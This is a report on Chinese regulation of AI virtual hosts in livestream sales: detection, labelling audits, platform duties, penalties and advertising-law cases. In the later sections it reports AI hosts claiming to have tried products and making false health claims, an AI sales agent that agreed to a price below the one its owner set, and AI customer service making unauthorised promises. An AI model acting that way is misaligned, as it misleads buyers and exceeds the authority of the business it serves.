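If a seller neither labels nor declares a virtual host, the platform has to recognise it from the picture and sound. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closed consultation on Guidelines for Detecting AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, TC260's guide covers how to design, apply and test detection software for text, images, audio and video, and particularly supports the "suspected" category. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, was still drafting its own requirements and evaluation methods in December 2025.

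Large companies keep releasing detectors. Meta and TikTok introduced theirs in 2026, according to the EBU (2026), an alliance of public broadcasters. Some of these tools, such as Google's SynthID, look for watermarks or metadata that some generators add. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by international experts, finds that techniques for identifying AI content without such signals have limited success.

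Checking a livestream repeatedly gives detection software more chances to find a synthetic host, but also more chances to flag a human by mistake. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a human seller in one check out of a thousand, and the platform checks her livestream every minute for eight hours. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is 1 − 0.999⁴⁸⁰, or about 38 percent. The platform can reduce this by requiring several positive checks in a row, but that helps less if the errors have a lasting cause, such as a camera filter that smooths her skin all day. For the same reason, a detector that misses a virtual host once may keep missing it.

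A notice that wrongly labels a human seller as AI-generated could drive away customers, but the Labelling Measures contain no procedure for contesting one. Appeals are also rare on platforms elsewhere. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when the platform mislabels human-made work as AI-generated.

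A host's behaviour may be a better clue than the video image. No human presenter stays on air for 24 hours, and the snack company's host repeats its script. A platform could ask the operator of any such livestream to declare that the host is virtual or explain the behaviour, without having to prove that the face is synthetic.

### Tests of whether labels work

Researchers have tested labelling on platforms outside mainland China by sampling public posts and uploading AI-generated files. Their results show how a scheme that depends on metadata works in practice.

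*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports two rounds of sampling on TikTok in 2025, in which 58 percent and then 41 percent of the AI content had no label. Creators had added almost all the labels, and the platform itself had added only one.

In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 percent. Whether a post was labelled depended on the generator, the platform and even the device used to upload it. Some failures began with the generator, since Meta did not seem to add the industry's standard provenance data to content from its own AI website. Labelling could be complete when the generator and the platform cooperated. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according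 to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested ten generators on 21 September 2026. They asked each for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street and got 17 files, because some tools made only one of the two. They uploaded the files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from empty accounts. After 24 hours, the platforms had automatically labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61 percent.

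| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

The two columns do not measure a trend, because the audits used different generators and different numbers of files. The second test had only eight YouTube uploads, so one more label would have raised YouTube's score by 12 points. In September, labels also counted if they appeared only in the post's description, where Instagram and YouTube put some of theirs and viewers must click to find them.

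The September test is more useful for showing where labelling fails. Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable signs of their origin. The other two came from the generator Luma, which added only a visible mark, and they accounted for five of the 23 unlabelled uploads. The other 18 unlabelled uploads carried machine-readable signs, but the platforms showed no label. Labelling was especially poor for Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Its files contained metadata, but platforms labelled only one of seven uploads.

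Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts they could. The platforms had removed most of the original signals, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools look for had survived. Google's is a watermark in the content itself. This result counts against China's decision to make metadata compulsory and watermarks optional, at least for content that moves between platforms. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) explains that platforms often discard metadata when people share images, to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

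These audits did not test mainland Chinese platforms, and no published audit appears to have measured how often those platforms keep or read hidden labels. They might do better because the law sets one record format, requires domestic generators to use it, and requires platforms to write their own entries, but they might also lose labels just as often. A 2025 industry standard, *人工智能生成合成内容标识管理能力要求*, sets out how outside assessors could rate a company's labelling, but it is voluntary.

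There appears to be no published test of how well platforms detect virtual hosts in livestreams. One would be fairly easy to run with a platform's permission. Researchers could open sales rooms with virtual and human hosts, declare AI use in only half of the virtual ones, and record which rooms received a notice, how long it took to appear, and how many human sellers the platform wrongly flagged. The CAC has reported that platforms have installed better recognition models and larger libraries, but without such a test nobody outside the platforms can tell how many undeclared hosts they catch.

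## What platforms must check, monitor and remove

Detecting virtual hosts is a small part of a platform's job. Articles 6 to 24 of the Livestream Measures also require the platform to verify who runs each sales room, monitor it, punish breaches and keep the evidence, whether the host is a person or a computer-generated figure. 李 and colleagues describe the platform as both a regulated business and an extension of the regulators, because officials could not check such a large and changing group of sellers one by one.

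### Checking who runs the room

Before a livestream room opens, the platform must verify the operator's name, its registration number, the address where it actually does business, its contact details and its licences, including a food business licence for a snack company. The platform keeps the details on file and must check them again at least every six months. If the published details change, the operator has three working days to tell the platform, which then has seven working days to verify and publish the new ones.

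Each January and July, the platform sends the operators' names, addresses, contact details and account information to the market regulator in the platform's province. If necessary, that regulator shares them with its counterpart in the province where the operator works. A platform based in Beijing would send a Hangzhou snack company's details to Beijing's regulator, which could pass them to Zhejiang's.

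If officials cannot reach an operator at its address, they tell the platform, which has five working days to remind the operator to update its details. If the operator does not do so, the platform must penalise it under the platform's own rules. The platform lifts the penalty once it has verified the new details.

The information listed in Article 9 does not include whether a room uses a virtual host, so a provincial regulator could know the name and address behind every room but not how many rooms use virtual hosts. Adding this to the report would be little extra work for platforms, since sellers already have to declare AI use.

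### Deciding which rooms to watch

Article 11 requires platforms to grade room operators by their compliance record, followers and visits, sales, type of goods and other indicators. Five kinds of operator need technical monitoring and live patrols:

- those with many followers
- those with large sales
- those whose marketers have strong influence
- those that have repeatedly broken the law
- those selling goods or services that affect consumers' life and health

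A platform must also promptly apply the same closer monitoring to operators and marketers that attract many complaints. A virtual host does not by itself put a room in a higher grade, but a platform can treat it as a risk under the words "other indicators". The snack company might qualify because it sells food, but the Measures do not specify which goods affect life and health. A platform that included all food would have to patrol a very large number of rooms.

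Article 13 requires every platform to employ specialist staff in proportion to its size and to monitor broadcasts as they happen, but it sets no ratio of staff to rooms. JD.com's digital hosts were on air for more than 14 million hours during the 2026 shopping festival. If one employee could follow 20 rooms at once, watching all of those broadcasts would take more than 700,000 working hours. Software therefore has to do most of the monitoring and refer doubtful cases to people.

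Some of this checking is easier with a virtual host because its script exists as text before the broadcast. A platform could check the script once and then look only for departures from it. This does not work for answers that a language model writes during the broadcast.

### Preventing false claims and impersonation

Article 17 requires platforms to take effective measures against room operators and marketers who use AI to spread false commercial information or impersonate others. 李 and colleagues apply it to fake promotional material, invented sales figures and reviews, and celebrity face swaps.

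Douyin had already acted against this kind of impersonation before the Measures took effect. It banned more than 1,000 accounts that had used AI to imitate the businessman Yu Donglai in unauthorised marketing, according to *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The number of accounts imitating one man also shows how easily sellers can copy a face.

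Article 17 is stricter than Article 19, which requires a platform to act when it knows, or should know, that a seller is harming consumers. 李 and colleagues compare Article 19 to the "red flag" principle, under which a platform cannot ignore an obvious breach, such as a product that regulators have publicly criticised or that has drawn many complaints. Article 17 applies regardless of what the platform knew or should have known, so a platform cannot defend itself by saying that nobody complained.

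The Measures do not define "effective". Officials are more likely to ask whether a platform had a working system and used it than whether it missed a single fake, because the second test would put every large platform in breach. Even a good system will catch some breaches more easily than others. Software can compare a face with a library of celebrity faces, but it cannot test a product or inspect a factory, so it can check a product claim only against the documents the seller has supplied.

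### Penalties, from a warning to the blacklist

Article 12 lists eight measures a platform can take against an operator, marketer or agency that breaks the law. From mildest to most severe, they are a warning, limits on functions, limits on traffic, suspension of the broadcast, a fixed period off air, closure of the account, a ban on registering again, and blacklisting. The platform's rules must set out when and by what procedure it uses each one, and how the seller can seek redress. The penalty must be proportionate to the breach.

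When a platform limits traffic, its recommendation system shows the room to fewer people. 李 and colleagues note that the Measures are the first to make this a regulatory tool in livestream selling. Shenzhen's market regulator presents it as more powerful than a fine, because a room without viewers earns nothing. It is also hard for a seller to detect, because a virtual host can lose viewers simply when they get bored. Article 12 requires a procedure and a means of redress but does not expressly require the platform to notify the seller each time it limits traffic.

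The blacklist has stronger safeguards. The platform must tell the seller the facts, reasons and legal basis, how long the listing will last, and how to appeal. It must review any appeal fairly and report the result, though Article 14 sets no deadline beyond "promptly". While the listing lasts, the platform must stop the seller from returning under a new account. When the listing period ends, it must remove the seller from the list and lift the related restrictions. The Measures encourage platforms to share their lists to keep a seller banned by one from moving to another.

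Only serious breaches of laws or administrative regulations justify blacklisting, and 李 and colleagues warn against using the blacklist more widely. The Livestream Measures are a departmental rule, which ranks below both. On a literal reading, a room operator that only forgot the continuous AI reminder under Article 37 could lose traffic or airtime but should not be blacklisted. An operator that used an AI clone of a doctor to sell fake medicine would also have broken several laws, so the platform could blacklist it.

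Platforms must act when regulators notify them of a breach, and must tell the market or internet regulator where they are based what measures they have taken. They must also report account closures, re-registration bans and blacklistings to provincial regulators. Article 23 requires them to make arrangements for customers with outstanding orders, so that buyers can still get refunds if a seller loses its livestream room.

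### Keeping the evidence

The platform must keep the replay, viewers' interactions with the room, the product page as it appeared at the time of the order, and the records of customer service, payment, delivery and returns for at least three years after each transaction is complete. 李 and colleagues explain that a host's spoken promises often persuade people to buy but used to be the hardest evidence for buyers to secure.

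A virtual host streaming around the clock at two megabits a second produces about 21.6 gigabytes of video a day, or nearly 24 terabytes over three years. The duty to keep records concerns information about transactions, so a platform could argue that it may delete hours without sales. Keeping the whole stream is safer, though, because a viewer may hear a claim at midnight and order in the morning.

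The replay records what the host told a viewer about peanuts, but not the product information the language model had received, the instructions it was following or the version that was running. The Measures do not require the platform to keep these. The snack company should have the vendor keep them for the same three years, because it may otherwise be unable to show whether the mistake came from its own product sheet or the vendor's software.

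### Duties written for human presenters

Several of the platform's duties apply only when there is a livestream marketer, who must be a natural person. The table shows which duties still apply when software drives the host.

| Duty | With a human presenter | With a software-driven host |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check before the first broadcast | The platform receives the presenter's verified name, identity number, address and qualifications | It knows only the room operator |
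| Continuing identity checks | The platform confirms that the person on air is the registered one | There is no registered presenter to compare |
| Reports in January and July | The regulator receives details of operators and presenters | It receives details of operators |
| Training | Presenters train before their first broadcast and every year | The platform still organises yearly legal study for operators |
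| Correcting slips of the tongue | The operator corrects them on the spot and keeps a record | The operator still reviews scripts beforehand and manages viewers' comments |
| Live monitoring and penalties | Both apply | Both apply |

Losing the identity check does little harm because the room operator is responsible for a virtual host, and the platform has already verified the operator.

However, a platform that continued to check faces could mistake a synthetic host for a real presenter. The snack company's host looks like a real employee. If the company had registered that employee as a presenter, the host might pass a face match while she was at home, because the check would confirm whose face was on the screen but not whether she was there. The company should therefore declare that the host is synthetic instead of listing the employee as its presenter.

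The training gap is easier to fill. Shenzhen's compliance guide for livestream selling, *深圳市直播带货合规指引*, uses a wider category of staff that includes store managers, operations staff and sales support as well as human hosts. The same approach would suit a virtual host, because people still write the script, load the product sheet and set the limits on what the language model may answer. They can make the mistakes that training is meant to prevent, but the national duty to train "marketers" does not cover them.

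The largest gap is in the duty to correct errors. A virtual host that loops a 20-minute script around the clock will repeat a misstated ingredient 72 times a day, whereas a human seller usually makes the mistake once and a colleague beside the camera can interrupt. There may be nobody in the room to stop the virtual host, so the operator may be held responsible for the false claim only after many viewers have heard it.

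Agencies have duties similar to those of platforms. 李 and colleagues stress at the end of their commentary that an agency must check its presenters' identities and qualifications, train them, supervise them and deal with their breaches. A vendor that supplies a virtual presenter has no equivalent duties under the Livestream Measures unless it also runs the livestream room. Replacing an agency's presenter with a vendor's software therefore removes a second set of checks.

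An amendment could fix most of this by requiring the operator of a software-driven host to name a person on duty who can stop the broadcast, and by extending the correction duty to the host's statements. The cost would fall mainly on small merchants, who like virtual hosts because nobody has to stay up. Letting one person supervise several rooms, with an alarm for risky questions, would preserve much of the saving.

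### What the platforms' own rules allow

Platforms may set stricter conditions than the law, and they differ widely on virtual hosts. Douyin published the first detailed rules, a set of 11 requirements, on 9 May 2023. According to Pandaily's *ByteDance’s Douyin Releases 11 Regulations about AIGC on Its Platform*, they make publishers responsible for AI content however it was generated and require virtual humans to be registered on the platform. Dao Insights' *Douyin tasks creators with labelling AI-driven content* adds that registration involves real-name authentication and a human must drive real-time interaction in livestreams.

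Douyin's last condition would rule out the snack company's host as designed, because a language model answers viewers. The company could probably comply by having an employee write or approve each reply before the host speaks it. It could also turn off replies at night and let the host read its script. Douyin set the condition in 2023, so a merchant should check the current seller rules before paying for a host that answers automatically.

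In March 2024, Yicai reported, Douyin announced that it would use detection technology, remove followers and ban accounts to combat misleading virtual characters, such as supposed foreigners who wanted to marry a Chinese citizen. Removing followers is a more precise penalty than a short suspension because it takes away the audience that the deception attracted.

WeChat Channels, the video service inside Tencent's messaging app, published draft rules that treated the use of AI figures in livestreams as low-quality content and prohibited it, while other leading platforms continued to allow virtual hosts, according to Le's *Tencent’s WeChat breaks ranks to ban digital influencers in live streaming*. An October 2026 post on the news portal Sina, 科技前沿笔记's *视频号AI短视频带货是否真实可靠？*, reported that WeChat Channels lets merchants use digital presenters in recorded short sales videos if they declare the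 AI content. The rules may differ because a platform can examine a recorded clip before recommending it.

Two recent notices from WeChat Channels also affect merchants that use no virtual host. On 20 October 2026 it began a drive against staged broadcasts, including those that pass off false footage as a live human stream, as 每经网 (2026) reported in *微信视频号开展直播剧本炒作专项治理*. On 3 December it threatened penalties for rooms that overlay text or images to imitate official platform badges or invent a rush of buyers, according to 每经网's *部分直播间虚构商品热销、限时抢购等氛围，微信视频号回应*. The penalties range from a pop-up reminder to reduced recommendations, an interrupted stream or a closed account. A merchant that adds its own "AI生成" label should therefore use a plain design that viewers won't mistake for the platform's own notice.

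Xiaohongshu, a social platform known for shopping advice, requires creators to disclose AI content and virtual figures. It bans automated account operation and the use of anyone's face or voice without permission, according to the summary *Xiaohongshu Releases AI Governance Rules to Regulate AI-Generated Content and Avatars*. By August 2026 it had acted against 420,000 AI-run accounts, according to *AI虚拟网红账号如何合规运营？* (购机向导录, 2026). A disclosed virtual host operated by staff seems to be acceptable, but one that ran the whole account without staff, including choosing products and posting replies, probably would not be.

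JD.com encourages its merchants to use virtual hosts and supplies them free of charge.

| Platform | Virtual hosts in livestreams | Main conditions | Penalties it has announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douyin | Allowed under the 2023 rules | Registration, real-name authentication, AI label, human-driven interaction | Removal of followers; account bans |
| WeChat Channels | Prohibited under its draft rules | Digital presenters allowed in declared short videos | Reminder, reduced recommendations, interrupted stream, streaming ban, account closure |
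| Xiaohongshu | Disclosure required for virtual figures | No automated accounts; permission for faces and voices | Action against automated accounts |
| JD.com | Promoted | Merchants use JD's own hosts | None specific to virtual hosts in its promotion |

Wondershare's virtual-host software also works on Kuaishou, and both Kuaishou and Taobao now check faces in real time. A merchant whose virtual host is cloned from an employee should ask each platform how its face checks treat a virtual host that has been declared as one.

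### Why some platforms promote virtual hosts and others restrict them

JD gains from virtual hosts because it supplies the technology, its marketplace earns from the sales, and the hosts fill hours when merchants would otherwise be off air. Four hours into the June 2026 shopping festival, the number of merchants using JD's hosts was up about sixfold from a year earlier and their sales had passed 70 million yuan, according to *当AI接管618，真人直播成为最硬的骨头？* (Evin, 2026). JD's customers mostly arrive intending to shop, so a host explaining a product at three in the morning does much the same job as a product page, but aloud.

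WeChat Channels depends more on personal trust. The commentator 龚进辉 (2026) argues in *演戏卖惨、剧本带货，微信视频号终于对“直播戏精”下手了* that its audience comes from WeChat's networks of acquaintances, so deception damages it more than it does Douyin or Kuaishou. Tencent also prefers human work elsewhere in the app. Zheng (2026) reports in *WeChat Bans AI-Generated Posts as Human Content Creators Get Pushed Aside* that when WeChat banned fully automated publishing in April 2026, a representative explained that it supports tools that assist creators but opposes content made entirely by programs.

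Platforms that recommend videos to people who have not searched for anything depend on holding attention, which gives them another reason to be cautious about virtual hosts. Each viewer has limited time, and a dull host takes a place in the feed that a better stream could fill. Hosts that stream around the clock make this worse because they never free the place. JD's own figures suggest that viewers leave an ordinary digital host in under a minute.

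Douyin wants merchants to use AI, and Evin notes that it offered them tools for making short videos and product images during the June festival, but its livestream rule requires a person to take part in the exchange with viewers. Its sister app, TikTok, has gone further in the United States, where TikTok Shop published a policy on 23 May 2026 that prohibits AI-generated voices, pre-recorded audio and still images in sales livestreams, according to PPC Land (2026). The policy ties enforcement to a seller's account score and access to commission. No Chinese-style livestream law required this, which suggests that the quality of the broadcasts is reason enough for a platform to restrict virtual hosts.

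Stricter platforms still face practical limits. 龚进辉 notes that software has trouble telling a staged quarrel from a real one, that platforms may penalize honest drama by mistake, and that banned sellers return through networks of other accounts. A ban on virtual hosts has the same weaknesses. It may also encourage merchants to hide virtual hosts they would have declared if the platform allowed them.

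### The snack company's room, from application to appeal

Suppose the invented snack company chooses a platform whose rules resemble Douyin's. On 2 March 2026 it applies with its registration number, Hangzhou address, contact details and food licence. The platform verifies these and opens a file. The company lists no human presenter, because the host is software, but it registers the virtual figure and uploads the employee's signed consent. To meet the platform's rule on live interaction, it agrees that staff will approve the language model's replies during the day and that at night the host will only read its script.

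In July the platform includes the company in its half-yearly report. It must recheck the company's details, including the food licence, by 2 September. The law does not list the employee's consent among the details to recheck, so the platform might not notice if she has withdrawn it, and the company has to keep track of that itself.

At 2:10 a.m. on 14 October, the vendor installs an update. The update resets the layout, which removes the company's AI label, and turns the automatic replies back on. Half an hour later, the platform's software detects both changes and sends a pop-up warning, which nobody sees. At 3:00 a.m. the platform cuts the stream, and in the morning it suspends the room for seven days.

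The missing label breaks Article 37, so the penalty falls under Article 12, which requires proportionality. The automatic replies break only the platform's own conditions. Article 12 covers breaches of laws, regulations and rules, so for the replies the company must rely on the service agreement and on Article 7, which requires platform rules to be open, fair and impartial.

The company appeals the same day. It submits the vendor's update log and asks the platform to check the replay, which shows the label was present until 2:10. It argues that this was a first breach, it lasted 50 minutes, few people were watching, and the company had declared the host when it opened the room. Blaming the vendor helps less, because Article 37 makes the operator responsible for the figure it uses. The log is still worth keeping for a claim against the vendor.

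The platform accepts that seven days was too long and shortens the suspension to three. But it decides on the fifth day, so the company has already lost two days more than it should have. The Measures set no deadline for deciding such an appeal and create no outside body to hear one. To get compensation, the company would have to negotiate with the platform or sue under the service agreement.

Customers who ordered before the suspension still receive their snacks, and the platform must help any who have a dispute. The platform also reports the suspension to the regulator where it is based, so officials can still investigate the missing label despite the appeal. Before the room reopens, the company puts an employee on call overnight with the power to stop the stream, and tells the vendor to install updates only during working hours.

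## What a virtual host may say about a product

China's laws on advertising, competition and consumer protection apply to a virtual host's claims as they do to a human seller's, with no separate list of what a virtual host may say. They are harder to apply to a virtual host because sellers often describe how a product tastes, feels or worked for them, and a virtual host cannot have tried it.

### Which law covers a claim

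The law that covers a claim depends partly on whether the host makes it live or in a recording. According to Huld's *Selling Through Livestreams in China?*, Article 35 of the Livestream Measures treats a livestream recommendation as commercial advertising if someone other than the seller, with "a certain level of influence", makes it in their own name or image. Huld notes that officials have not yet defined this level of influence. Article 35 also has a final category that allows for other cases.

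An unknown virtual host in a merchant's own livestream room does not fit the first category well, because it is not a person and it speaks for the seller. Its live claims fit better as commercial promotion under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which bans false or misleading claims about goods. If the merchant posts the same claims in a clip, the Advertising Law applies.

Under Article 55 of the Consumer Protection Law, a buyer defrauded by a seller can claim three times the price, or 500 yuan if that is more, on top of a refund. A buyer deceived into paying 40 yuan for biscuits could therefore claim 500 yuan plus the refund.

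Drugs, medical devices, health foods and formula foods for medical purposes have stricter rules, and officials must review advertisements for them before publication. Advertisements for ordinary snacks need no review, but sellers may not claim that a snack has the benefits of a health food. In April 2026, SAMR opened a six-month campaign on online food sales, and its notice targeted ordinary food that sellers "state or imply" can improve health or prevent or treat disease.

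### Why a virtual host cannot be an endorser

The Advertising Law defines an endorser as a natural person, legal person or other organisation, other than the advertiser, that recommends or vouches for a product in its own name or image. A virtual figure has no legal personality, so 耿 concludes that it cannot be an endorser. It therefore cannot breach an endorser's duties, including Article 38's rule against recommending a product one has not used, and officials have to hold the companies behind it responsible.

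Li Yunkai, a partner at a Beijing law firm, says that current rules do not require a product's endorser to be a real person, according to 封面新闻's *AI“演员”方桃子被罚的背后* (2026). Zhu Wei, a law professor who sits on the China Advertising Association's legal and ethics committee, also thinks it is wrong to simply rule out endorsements by purely virtual figures. Zhu treats endorsement by a real celebrity's authorised double as ordinary endorsement, for which the celebrity can be responsible.

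耿's reading fits the statutory definition better. The disagreement has little effect on most products, since all three accept that virtual figures may appear in advertisements. It matters more for health foods and medical devices, because the Advertising Law bans endorsers for both. On a literal reading, a virtual figure could promote a health food that no celebrity may promote. The Shanghai lawyer Li Haiquan disagrees, arguing that the ban applies to anything that has the effect of a recommendation. A commentary in Beijing Youth Daily, *AI虚拟人代言美瞳被罚，为行业划出合规红线* (2026), also applies the ban, while accepting that a virtual figure is not legally an endorser. Their view suits the purpose of the ban, but the definition would need to be amended to settle the question.

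The snack company's virtual host is a copy of a real employee. She is probably not an endorser, because she works for the seller and few viewers know her. If the company cloned a film star instead, the star would probably be an endorser and would need to have tried the biscuits.

### The Fang Taozi case

Fang Taozi (方桃子) is the heroine of an AI-generated short drama about a small-town girl who wants to become a model. The series appeared on Douyin on 12 June 2026, and its director said it had passed 220 million plays there by 25 July. The director gave the character freckles, dark circles and patchy foundation so that she would look less like other AI actors. Two days after the series began, the character got her own account, which showed her cooking, exercising and buying flowers, according to 凤凰网's *“戴了一天很舒服”，没有眼睛的AI演员代言美瞳被罚6.8万* (2026).

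The account of Fang Taozi, an AI character, gained more than 400,000 followers in a month, and its first paid job was a video for NUTNUTLOOK coloured contact lenses. In it, she said she had worn the lenses all day, that they were comfortable, and that one of their features let her blink without worry. Reports of the official decision date the video to 3–5 August, though 凤凰网 gives 31 July. It drew more than 70,000 likes, and the brand promoted the lenses in its own livestreams as the ones Fang Taozi wore. Viewers soon asked how an AI character could know whether a lens was comfortable. The operator took the video down, blamed a lack of professional knowledge and suspended its commercial work.

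The market regulator in Guangzhou's Panyu district opened a case on 11 August and issued its decision on 13 November. The decision notice appeared on Credit Guangdong, the province's website for company penalties. According to 扬子晚报's *AI演员方桃子接美瞳广告争议有后续* (2026), the regulator found two breaches:

- The lenses are a class III medical device, the category with the highest risk, and the operator had published the advertisement without a review certificate.
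- The character's account of wearing them invented the effects of using the product, which made the advertisement false.

The regulator ordered the operator, Guangzhou Wode Yingshi Culture Media (广州我的影视文化传媒有限公司), to stop the advertising and fined it 68,288 yuan (about US$10,000). 新闻大连's *AI女主代言美瞳被认定为虚假广告！被罚6.82万余元* (2026) reports that the advertiser was a separate company in Anhui, and the press coverage mentions no penalty for that company. The operator was liable in its own right because it had made the video and published it on the character's account. 耿 explains that this made it both the advertising agent and the publisher under advertising law.

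The fine equalled the advertising fee, which the operator never received because the order was not completed. 凤凰网 reports that the fine was based on the third paragraph of Article 55 of the Advertising Law, which covers agents and publishers of false advertisements. That paragraph normally sets a fine of three to five times the advertising fee, whereas fines for unreviewed advertisements under Article 58 start at the amount of the fee. The regulator may have reduced the fine or used Article 58 to set the amount, but the reports do not explain which.

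Accounts also differ on why the case was a first. 中国经济网's *被罚6.8万！AI网红方桃子带货翻车* (2026) calls it the first fine over an AI virtual human endorsing a medical device, while Yicai's commentary calls it possibly China's first administrative penalty over endorsement by an AI virtual human. The case was not the first penalty for AI in advertising, since a Beijing regulator acted in 2025 against a company that faked a television presenter. It concerned a recorded advertisement on a video account, so it did not test the Livestream Measures.

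### Opinions and invented experience

Li Haiquan told 凤凰网 that neither breach depended on AI. A human celebrity who had never worn the lenses would have broken the law by saying the same words, and a human's advertisement would have needed the same review. But a human could have made the statement true by wearing the lenses for a day, which a virtual figure cannot do.

The regulator found Fang Taozi's contact lens advertisement false even though many viewers knew that she was an AI character, so an "AI生成" label gives a merchant little protection if its host invents an experience. A merchant might argue that nobody believes an AI character really wears contact lenses, just as nobody treats a cartoon animal's praise of breakfast cereal as evidence. 耿 answers that Fang Taozi's words were not ordinary artistic expression, because they described a natural person's physical experience of the product.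 Her realistic face and daily video diary also made the words sound more like testimony than a cartoon's would.

In 程's *AI网红翻车，到底谁在说“亲测有效”* (2026), Yan Xiaoqing, who heads a digital advertising institute in Zhejiang, distinguishes a subjective impression of a face cream, such as "I think it's moisturising", from a description of use that somebody could check, such as "I wore it for a day and my skin became moister". Wu Yongan, a judge's assistant at the Hangzhou Internet Court, warns that a digital human's claim to have "tested it personally" may count as inventing the effects of using the product, and that the company actually operating the figure would be responsible.

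The distinction works well for a human host, who can have an impression without having to prove it. A virtual host has no impressions either, so even the first remark is untrue if viewers take it literally. That remark is less risky mainly because it describes no event or result that a buyer would rely on. The safest rewording attributes the impression to people who tried the product. For example, "Our product team finds it moisturising" can be true, and the company can name the people who tried it.

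Virtual figures can sell a product without claiming to have used it. 耿 cites AYAYI, a realistic digital human who appeared in a Porsche video that presented the car's exterior, cabin and specifications. According to Yicai's commentary, it is also acceptable for virtual figures to report product specifications or published test data.

Videos of invented experiences are quick to make. 程 reports that a journalist uploaded three or four photographs and a script and, about 12 minutes later, had a 15-second video of a "blogger" eating at a restaurant and praising the food. 凤凰网 reports that some agencies offer brands videos of virtual people using a product without asking for a sample. A company that buys such a video cannot support the "tested" claim by naming someone who tested the product.

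### The Changping case

On 7 September 2026 SAMR published a batch of cases about false promotion in online food sales. In one, a company in Beijing's Changping district used an AI virtual human in its shop's livestream room to sell an ordinary food. The host told viewers that the food would help improve their immunity. Legal Daily reports that the host also promised better resistance to illness.

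The district's market regulator found the claims misleading, ordered the company to stop and fined it 5,000 yuan (about US$740) under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Xinhua describes this as the first typical case in Beijing, in the roughly seven months since the Livestream Measures took effect, of an AI virtual human in a livestream falsely promoting ordinary food as having health functions. SAMR cited the case to make the point that using an AI virtual human does not remove liability for false promotion.

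The fine came from the competition law because Article 37 of the Livestream Measures sets no penalty of its own.

The Changping claim would have been unlawful from any seller, and it is a more useful warning for the snack company than the case of Fang Taozi's lenses. The company does not sell medical devices, but a host that talks about nuts all day can easily start making health claims.

### When a language model answers

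A language model's answers about benefits and prices, and any promises it makes, can get the company into trouble. If a viewer asks whether peanut biscuits are good for cholesterol, a general-purpose model may reply that peanuts contain unsaturated fats, which can help to lower it. The nutritional point is reasonable, but in a sales livestream the answer implies that an ordinary biscuit helps to prevent disease. The company should therefore block health questions altogether, because checking answers for scientific accuracy would not solve the problem.

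The consequences of a wrong price depend on whether the model can change the price on the order page. If it can't, and the host announces two bags for 19.9 yuan while the order page charges 39.8, the buyer sees the true price before paying and has probably agreed to it. The announcement is still misleading, and she may have a good case for a refund. If the model can change the price, the order may go through at 19.9. Under Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law, using an automated system to conclude a contract binds the party that uses it. The company could ask a court to cancel the contract for serious misunderstanding, but under the Civil Code it normally has only 90 days after discovering the mistake to do so.

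This has happened outside livestreaming. 中国之声 reported in August 2026 on a man surnamed Li who let a second-hand marketplace's AI agent handle the sale of his sound card. He had priced it at 1,000 yuan, but the agent agreed to 400 when a buyer bargained. Li noticed only after the buyer had placed the order, which he then closed. The snack company can avoid the problem by having its host read prices from the order system and not letting the model negotiate.

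Promises cause the most complaints. The China Consumers Association reported in August 2026 that AI customer service systems had made clear commitments about fees, discounts and after-sales terms, which businesses refused to honour after customers had bought something. According to Legal Daily, the businesses argued that an AI answer did not represent the company or had no legal effect. In one complaint, the system promised a coupon that never arrived, and the platform's staff replied that the AI's promise did not count.

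This excuse is weak in a sales room, because the company chose the model, put it in front of customers and profits when they believe it. If the host offers refunds on opened bags and a viewer relies on that offer when she orders, she can reasonably argue that it became part of the deal. The company's position is stronger if the promise was absurd, such as a free car with every purchase, or if the viewer tricked the model into making it. A notice that answers are for reference only might help the company in those cases, but it should not cancel an ordinary promise about refunds.

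### The customer service standard

A national standard on human and AI customer service, GB/T 47746—2026, took effect on 1 September 2026. *我国首个AI客服协同国标9月1日实施* (钟, 2026) describes it as China's first standard on how the two should work together. AI handles simple, standard questions, while people handle complex or safety-related ones. Customers must be able to reach a human easily and not have to repeat themselves after the transfer. The system should also transfer them automatically after a set number of failed exchanges, or when it detects anger or an emergency.

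News reports often describe the standard as forbidding businesses from denying responsibility for their AI's replies. That claim comes from Wu Yansong, who helped draft the standard. Wu told 中国之声 that a business cannot refuse to keep a promise just because an AI made it, and must take responsibility for the content of the replies. Speaking to Legal Daily, however, Wu put this as advice, urging companies to include AI answers in their commitments.

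The standard is recommended but not binding, so officials cannot fine a company for ignoring it. Wu expects it to matter indirectly, because market regulators can refer to it when they judge service under the Consumer Protection Law, and courts can treat it as evidence of normal industry practice. It could also bind a company that promises in its own terms to follow it. Contract and consumer law require companies to keep their promises to customers, so a company that ignores the standard may still have to honour what its host offered.

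A sales host that answers viewers' questions does much the same work as customer service, though whether it counts as customer service is open to argument. Under the standard's approach, the snack company should send a question about peanut allergy to a person, since a wrong answer could injure someone. If nobody is on duty at night, the host should tell the viewer to read the ingredients on the packet and say nothing more on the question.

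### Reviewing answers in advance and correcting them on air

Article 30 of the Livestream Measures requires advance review, which suits a script well because an employee can read every line, remove "I tried it" and check each claim against the packet. 程 reports that Gao Yandong, a policy researcher in Zhejiang, also advises merchants to state where any customer opinions come from and to keep the product documents and broadcast records.

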